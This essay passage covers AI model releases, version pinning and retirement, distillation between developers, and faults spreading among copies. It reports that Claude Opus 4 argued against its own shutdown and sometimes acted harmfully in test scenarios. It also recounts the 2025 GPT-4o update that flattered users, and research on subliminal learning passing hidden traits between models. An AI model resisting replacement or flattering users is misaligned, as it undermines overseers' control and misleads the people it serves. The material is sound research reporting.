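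OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first customers got GPT-6 Astra. Before letting more of its own staff use the new model in Codex, OpenAI evaluated its behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central program that can stop a model's work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In early tests, GPT-6.2 was easier to talk into breaking its rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests.

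This release was less staggered. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API together. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from OpenAI's safety report that the company still planned to limit the version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work to a small approved group. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as releasing models first to selected partners and slowing some releases.

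Smaller updates go through tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two existing models, covers tests of health advice, false statements, obedience to restrictions and attempts to get round the models' rules. OpenAI has reason to check changes of this size, because it had to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Updates that reach only some users

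After a release, people who use a model under the same name may still get different versions. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that users of the free and cheapest plans got the update, while the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. Plus and Pro users got the new behaviour only after they had used up their GPT-6 messages and ChatGPT switched them to another model.

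Those message limits show that hardware also affects who gets a new model. A larger model needs more processors per user, and older models still in use take up some of the available processors. When OpenAI announced in May that it would retire two little-used models from ChatGPT, it said this would help it serve its newest ones.

Customers can add to the delay. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, began in large organisations with a two-week preview for administrators. The model was off by default, so approved researchers had no access during those two weeks unless their administrator turned it on.

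### Why some copies stay as they are

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October 2026 but left it on the API, and by mid-November had set no date for ending API access. It plans a similar but quicker retirement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it introduced in ChatGPT on 9 July and aims to remove on 23 December. An ordinary ChatGPT user therefore has to change models after about half a year, while a company using the API can often keep the old one much longer.

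Companies build software around the details of a model's behaviour. A program that sorts insurance claims may need the model's answers in a particular format, and an update that makes the model better on average could break the program. Providers therefore offer pinned versions, each with a fixed set of weights and usually a date in its name. A programmer who requests "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" keeps getting that version, while a name ending in "latest" lets the provider substitute a newer one. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, a guide for coding agents that upgrade other software, tells them to leave a deliberately pinned version alone unless the user asks for the change. Its examples include tests and comparisons, which are no longer valid if the model changes halfway through.

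The GPT-4o version from August 2024 will stay on the API until 14 January 2027, without receiving any of the improvements made over nearly two and a half years. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews, though it can give less for safety or legal reasons. It gave GPT-4o users three months' notice.

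Requests to a pinned version work until it is shut down at the end of the period, then return an error, as the trade blog Private DevOps explains. They aren't automatically sent to its successor. Microsoft's Azure also sells access to OpenAI's models but retires them on its own schedule, so a version can disappear from one service while remaining available on the other.

Some customers have trained their own variants of a model on OpenAI's service, and these stop working when OpenAI shuts down the original. An adapter trained for one set of weights can't simply be attached to another, because it learned to correct the particular numbers in the old set. Customers would have to train again, and OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027. After that, they would have to use instructions to get the same behaviour from a newer model,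 or switch to another supplier.

Downloaded weights can stay the same forever, because only the computer's owner can replace them. Someone running Kimi K3 might need a few hours to download a better version, but could take a year to decide to, or never do it. Some owners will want to keep the old version for the same reasons that API customers pin theirs.

### The slowest stage, and what would shorten it

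For someone who uses a frontier model through an app, testing the model and fixing the problems found is the slowest stage between finished weights and a new version. If OpenAI could have sent Astra's weights to every server instantly, its customers' 27-day wait would have been perhaps an hour shorter. When software is pinned to a specific version, the customer usually takes even longer to decide to switch.

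More computing power would shorten some of the testing, since identical copies can divide the tests among themselves. But it would do less to speed up feedback from early users or the discovery of problems that appear only after weeks of work. If the tests reveal a serious fault, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer has to retrain the model and repeat the tests.

Safeguards that a developer can reuse should also save time. GPT-5.5 reached the API late because it needed different protections there, but GPT-6.2 reached the API and the apps on the same day. OpenAI may have already had the protections ready, or it may have waited until both releases were ready. Smaller changes might need less testing, which is partly how Cursor can release a version every five hours. Its model does one kind of work, and each version differs only slightly from the last. A developer couldn't safely use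 the same schedule for a new model that may be able to break into computer systems.

Much of the customer's work is rewriting instructions and comparing answers, and software can do a good part of it. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to move a project to the recommended replacement model, then running typical requests through both models and comparing their answers, speed and cost before switching. An agent could do this in an afternoon for a small program with good tests. A hospital or a bank would still need someone to approve the change, and might have to repeat checks that took months the first time.

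## How fast a capability passes from one developer to others

OpenAI can put an update on its own servers within hours, but it does not want to give the same improvement to a rival. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began a dispute about how soon rivals get such improvements anyway, on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both were then writing.

Yudkowsky thought a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. He expected the decisive advances to be a few deep insights about how minds work, which one small team might find and keep to itself. An AI that used them to improve itself might pull far ahead in days or weeks, too quickly for competitors to catch up. He also doubted that AIs from different projects could easily trade skills, since each would store its knowledge in its own way.

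Hanson expected ability to come from many small improvements and a large stock of knowledge. He thought no project could produce all of that alone, so developers would buy from one another and imitate each other's products. He noted that farming and industry also began in a few places, and that the gains from industry spread more widely than those from farming because people by then had better ways to share what they knew. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in days without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that one program could outdo years of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought success at a single board game was little evidence about minds that need many different tools.

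The size of a leader's advantage depends largely on how long an improvement takes to leak to rivals, compared with how long the leader takes to make the next one. Suppose rivals always trail by four months. If the leader's software doubles in efficiency once a year, theirs is about 80 per cent as efficient. But if doublings keep getting shorter, as in the earlier example with r at 2, the leader's software becomes 32 times as efficient within 85 days, so a four-month lead is very large.

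Patel argues that if every firm can run copies of equally skilled workers, a firm's main protection is its private data and trained models. How well these protect it depends on how hard it is for other firms to get the same ability another way.

### What each route carries and leaves behind

A published method gives other developers the idea and, often, enough detail to try it, but not the data or the hardware. Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) credits the Chinese developer DeepSeek with two such methods, MLA (a design for a model's attention layers) and GRPO (a training method). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses MLA, and Cursor trained a version of Composer with a modified form of GRPO. Ho adds that leading companies read the literature too, so publication doesn't especially favour developers who are behind.

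Developers can also rediscover a method that nobody published. Just knowing that something works is a reason to spend money on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. A developer who rediscovers a method avoids some dead ends but still has to experiment and then train a model, which Ho supposes might take three months.

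Staff who change jobs take practical knowledge with them, including what failed, but leave the weights and data behind. They can carry this knowledge to the leading developers as well as away from them, and higher pay draws people towards the leaders. According to Ho, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, others get all of its trained capabilities that day, but not the training data or the skill to make a successor. Someone who stole private weights would get much the same thing.

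Distillation passes on whatever capabilities show in the teacher model's answers. It needs fairly little data, and Ho says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. However, small student models lose a good deal of the teacher's capability, as DeepSeek found when it distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Weights used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
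|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Ho looked for a way to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. He thinks distillation comes closest, because it helps followers more than leaders and may reduce the computing power they need several-fold. He doubts that the reduction is tenfold across a broad range of abilities. Learning to reason in many settings also usually requires developers to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

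### How Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. By 20 March, less than eight weeks later, Cursor had released Composer 2, a coding model built on them. Cursor didn't mention Kimi at first. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to it and pressed the company for an explanation. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss" in a post that Dataconomy quotes. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

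Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built on K2.5. Cursor chose K2.5 after testing base models' programming knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of a changing state. It then trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks in close imitations of real Cursor sessions.

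A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into its base, Moonshot's K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so if both figures are right, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵. The open weights saved Cursor that first quarter, along with whatever Moonshot spent learning how to build the base model.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, run by Cursor |
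|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work and ran with the same tools Composer trained on. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points more than Moonshot had reported for the base model, K2.5. Cursor clearly made K2.5 much better at working inside Cursor, but the evidence that it improved at coding in general is weaker.

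The next version, Composer 2.5, used the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that it came close to the leading models in independent tests. It scored 63 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. It cost 44 cents a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus. Cursor is now training models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, which could end its dependence on Moonshot for a base model.

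### Accusations of large-scale distillation

Moonshot gave K2.5 away, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude*, 2026). Anthropic said it had identified the firms with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and reports from unnamed partners.

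Anthropic said that MiniMax, which it accuses of copying Claude, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. MiniMax would still have had to train on Claude's answers before its own model improved.

Distillation seems to have mattered much more for some firms than for others. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 distillation needed. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long on average, they totaled only about 1.2 billion tokens. Unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, Claude's answers probably account for little of DeepSeek's overall ability.

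CNN asked all three firms for comment but published no reply from them. In the same report, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, Liu (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar charge that OpenAI made to a US congressional committee earlier that month. By July, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba and Z.ai, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

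The dispute grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for such claims, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American charges baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to DW. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

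The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable in June, only weeks before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, which can take days, but is unlikely to have used them in the months of training before that. It could have used answers from older Claude models for longer.

A test of K3's hacking skills offers indirect evidence of distillation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave models 41 flaws in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 took full control of the target in none of the 41 cases, while the leading American models did so in 20. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see few examples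 of such work. The Decoder therefore thinks distillation may explain why K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. The result is consistent with that explanation, but a developer that hadn't used distillation could get the same result by neglecting hacking in its own training.

### How to read a lag off an index

Capability lag is the time between a score's first appearance in one group of models and its appearance in another. If a follower's model comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which a leader's model scored at least as high, then

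lag = D − T

On 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 in reaching a score of about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the formula can't be used to estimate how long open models will take to reach that score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls that delay the forward-looking gap and notes that estimating it requires a forecast.

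Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open models lag behind the most capable models, repeating the comparison for every day of the period it studies. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier with 153.5. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. The average lag is four months under this generous rule, and six months if the open model's original score must be higher.

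*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses separate benchmarks instead. It measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a score threshold to when an open model does. The thresholds are usually 5 percentage points apart. The post covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 such crossings. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings to include, and the researchers overruled it in some cases.

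| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks in the LessWrong post | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks in the LessWrong post | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

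Chinese models' longer average lag partly reflects earlier years, when the best open models were often Meta's.

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured hacking skills directly. On 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had far fewer such simulations, and says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag in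 hacking at six to seven months, so the gap may not have kept narrowing.

### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

Developers can train on the public benchmarks or on very similar tasks. The difference between the public and private results in the LessWrong post suggests that open developers do this more. Epoch AI also points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

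The lag may be longer, judging by Epoch's own figures. Epoch reports an average gap of eight points in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty installation there can lower the models' scores. The LessWrong post also warns that closed developers have had some access to a few of the benchmarks it counts as private.

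The gap on benchmarks can grow while the gap in useful ability shrinks. In the LessWrong data, the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. K3's developer, Moonshot, conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

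Abilities take longer to reach models that people can run at home. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. A model with 27 billion weights at four bits each takes up 13.5 GB, which fits on a good gaming card. Kimi K3 is more than 100 times that size.

### Whether copying has narrowed leads

Copying seems to have kept trailing developers closer to the leaders than their hardware alone would allow. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points less than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ordinary progress over those months explains a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained. If they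 improve tenfold a year, the unexplained factor is about four. Distillation, borrowed methods, training aimed at benchmarks and Moonshot's own ideas could all have contributed.

However, the lead has not been shrinking steadily. The general lag rose from three months to four, the lag on the private benchmarks has grown since early 2025, and the figures for hacking have both risen and fallen. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States. So far this is closer to Hanson's view that improvements spread to other developers, but no project has yet improved itself as fast as Yudkowsky imagined. Ho expects that leaders may extend their lead if they can run more of the best AIs on their own research, even if the gap in computing stays the same.

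To measure this spread better, testers would have to give every new model, open or closed, the same unpublished tasks and the same budget in the month it appears. They would also need to know when each ability first existed inside the leading companies, because these companies can use a model well before releasing it.

The abilities that leaders sell only to some customers, or block entirely, should show how much followers rely on distillation. If followers match those abilities as quickly as they match ordinary coding, they are probably developing them independently. If they stay close on coding but fall further behind on the abilities they can't query, then distillation accounts for much of their progress, and a leader could lengthen its lead by withholding its best model.

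## Whether faults spread with the copies, and what backups can undo

A developer who builds on someone else's open weights gets the model's mistakes along with its skills, because the same file holds both. Every copy that a company runs for its own customers also has both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that every accountant has a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a certain tax rule. Among 1,000 accountants who trained separately, about ten will get it wrong, and their colleagues can correct them. If 1,000 copies of one digital accountant do the work instead, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all get it wrong; otherwise they all get it right. The expected number of wrong accountants is ten either way, but when the copies are wrong, a client who asks another copy for a second opinion gets the same bad advice.

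### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked good in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward probably made the model more agreeable. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. As with Cursor's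 Composer, training raised the score without producing the behaviour the developer wanted.

OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version, and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that they were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

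OpenAI says some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to its over-the-top praise and opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results. The company later called this the wrong decision.

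OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users whom the update could reach, though not all of them were necessarily harmed. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, so the fault was removed about four days after the update had finished rolling out.

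The restored version, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Restoring a backup removes a fault completely only if the backup predates the fault, but an older backup also lacks more of the later improvements.

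### Mistakes that different models share

A customer could guard against such faults by using models from several companies, if those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

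Random guessing is a low baseline for judging shared errors, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer. They then scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

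The researchers also measured how alike the models' writing was by compressing their answers to unrelated questions. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. Pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.17 on the error scale, and pairs with the least similar averaged 0.09. Models may share more errors than chance predicts partly because every model tends to get some hard questions wrong. The comparison is still some help to a customer choosing a second model, since a model's writing may be a better guide to its likely mistakes than its maker's name.

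Voting corrects fewer errors when the voters make the same mistakes. If 15 independent voters were each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

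Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes people already knew. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the earlier formula for averaging estimates, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. The real difference may be smaller, because the human figures come from other research and because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

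Different models are still much less alike than copies of one model. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviews its top quarter. If every firm uses the same model and gets the same ranking, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each firm picks a model at random, about 20 per cent get none. If the rankings themselves were completely random, 0.3 per cent would get none. Some of the 20 per cent are presumably poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also reject.

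### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies can also pass on faults when they pool what they learn. Before one model trains on another's answers, a developer can search the answers for anything objectionable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait could get through even when the answers had nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the procedure:

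1. The researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists. It starts from the same weights as the teacher but never gets the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a second student, trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

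In the original experiments, the first student often named the teacher's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when they used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

The effect reappeared in the 2026 replication, sometimes very strongly. When the trait was a fondness for Donald Trump, a student based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the second student. Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the trait, since a classifier did barely better than guessing at telling a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. But the results varied widely. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals,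 and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect with any trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the numbers passing through the teacher's network in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including lists of numbers. As the student learns to match those lists, its own network shifts in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the trait. A different model represents owls by a different direction, so the lists do not have this effect on it.

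Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained a small adapter, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's instructions. In one case, a student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time under the instructions it had trained with, but only 13 per cent of the time with no instructions, close to its starting rate of 9 per cent. They consider the effect too fragile to be a reliable way of passing on behaviour. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect beyond lists of numbers, in all eight new tasks it tested, again with adapters. It also presents a method that blocks the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

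The risk is therefore greatest among copies of one model, which share their starting weights, and where developers use adapters to save computing power. If a rival trains a different model on GPT-4o's answers, that model is unlikely to pick up a hidden trait this way. It could still learn to flatter people, because flattery is visible in the answers.

### What restoring a checkpoint leaves as it was

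Restoring a checkpoint brings back the model's earlier behaviour, but it does not undo what a faulty copy has already done. If the copy has sent a payment, deleted a customer's only records or persuaded someone to stop taking a medicine, somebody has to deal with the consequences separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. No rollback could have reversed these cases, though they cover more than the April update and so don't measure the harm it did.

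A rollback also does not fix downloaded weights, which stay faulty until their owners replace them. Researchers can benefit from having copies that the developer cannot withdraw. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer lets outsiders train it, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can still download.

Restoring an earlier model also leaves memories stored outside it unchanged. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so in general. If the April version had noted that a user's business plan was brilliant, the restored version would read that note and might keep praising the plan. The operator could restore the earlier notes too, but would lose anything accurate the copies had written since. If the software records which version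 wrote each note, the operator can review just the faulty version's notes. Similarly, a student model trained on data from a faulty teacher model keeps what it learned after the developer restores the teacher.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

Restoring an old version is possible only if someone has kept it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models and of models it uses heavily inside the company. Its reasons go beyond recovering from faults. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can learn from comparing old ones with new. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and when it had no acceptable way to object, it sometimes behaved harmfully. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to act this way if retirement doesn't mean deletion. Its most speculative reason is that models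 might have interests of their own.

Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and stores a record of the interview with the weights. It does not promise to act on the answers, but when Claude Opus 3 asked for a place to publish its reflections, the company gave the model a newsletter. The essay *Model weight preservation* calls the commitments a good precedent but doubts that storing weights does much directly for the models' welfare.

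Stored weights are useful for tracing a fault, because researchers can put the same questions to each version and find out which update introduced the problem. They could do this even for a fault that nobody thought to test for when the versions were new, such as a form of flattery. But stored weights also preserve the faults. If a model turned out to be good at helping people make weapons, a thief could steal its saved weights, and the developer might be wiser to delete them.

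### When one fix can reach every copy

Defenders of copying can reply that the accountants in the earlier example are harder to correct than the copies. Someone would have to find the ten who misunderstood the rule and teach each of them separately, whereas one corrected set of weights fixes all 1,000 copies. Rare faults are also noticed sooner when there are many copies. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks. A person who does ten tasks a day would see it about once every three years, and might take it for bad luck. A million copies working at the same rate would produce 1,000 cases a day, enough for an operator who collects complaints to see a pattern.

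The GPT-4o case supports this reply up to a point. OpenAI controlled the servers, had an earlier version ready and could reduce the problem within hours by editing the instructions. Users recognised the flattery immediately because it was absurd. Yet the company had already tried the update on a small group, a staged release meant to catch faults, and that group's reactions counted in the update's favour. People rarely complain about an error they enjoy or cannot recognise, however many copies make it, so if the praise had been subtler, the same signals could have kept the update in place for months.

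Users can also resist a fix. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after protests from people who had grown attached to it. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company later rescheduled the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, by which time nearly a dozen lawsuits blamed it for harm to users. Only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. Customers who pin a version also miss later corrections.

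A central fix therefore works best when the model is hosted, the fault is obvious and people can reverse its effects, as with a wrong figure in a draft report. It helps much less when the fault stays hidden while the copies act on it. If 1,000 copies have filed wrong tax returns for accountants' clients for a year, the developer can fix every copy in an afternoon, but the clients must still amend a year of returns.
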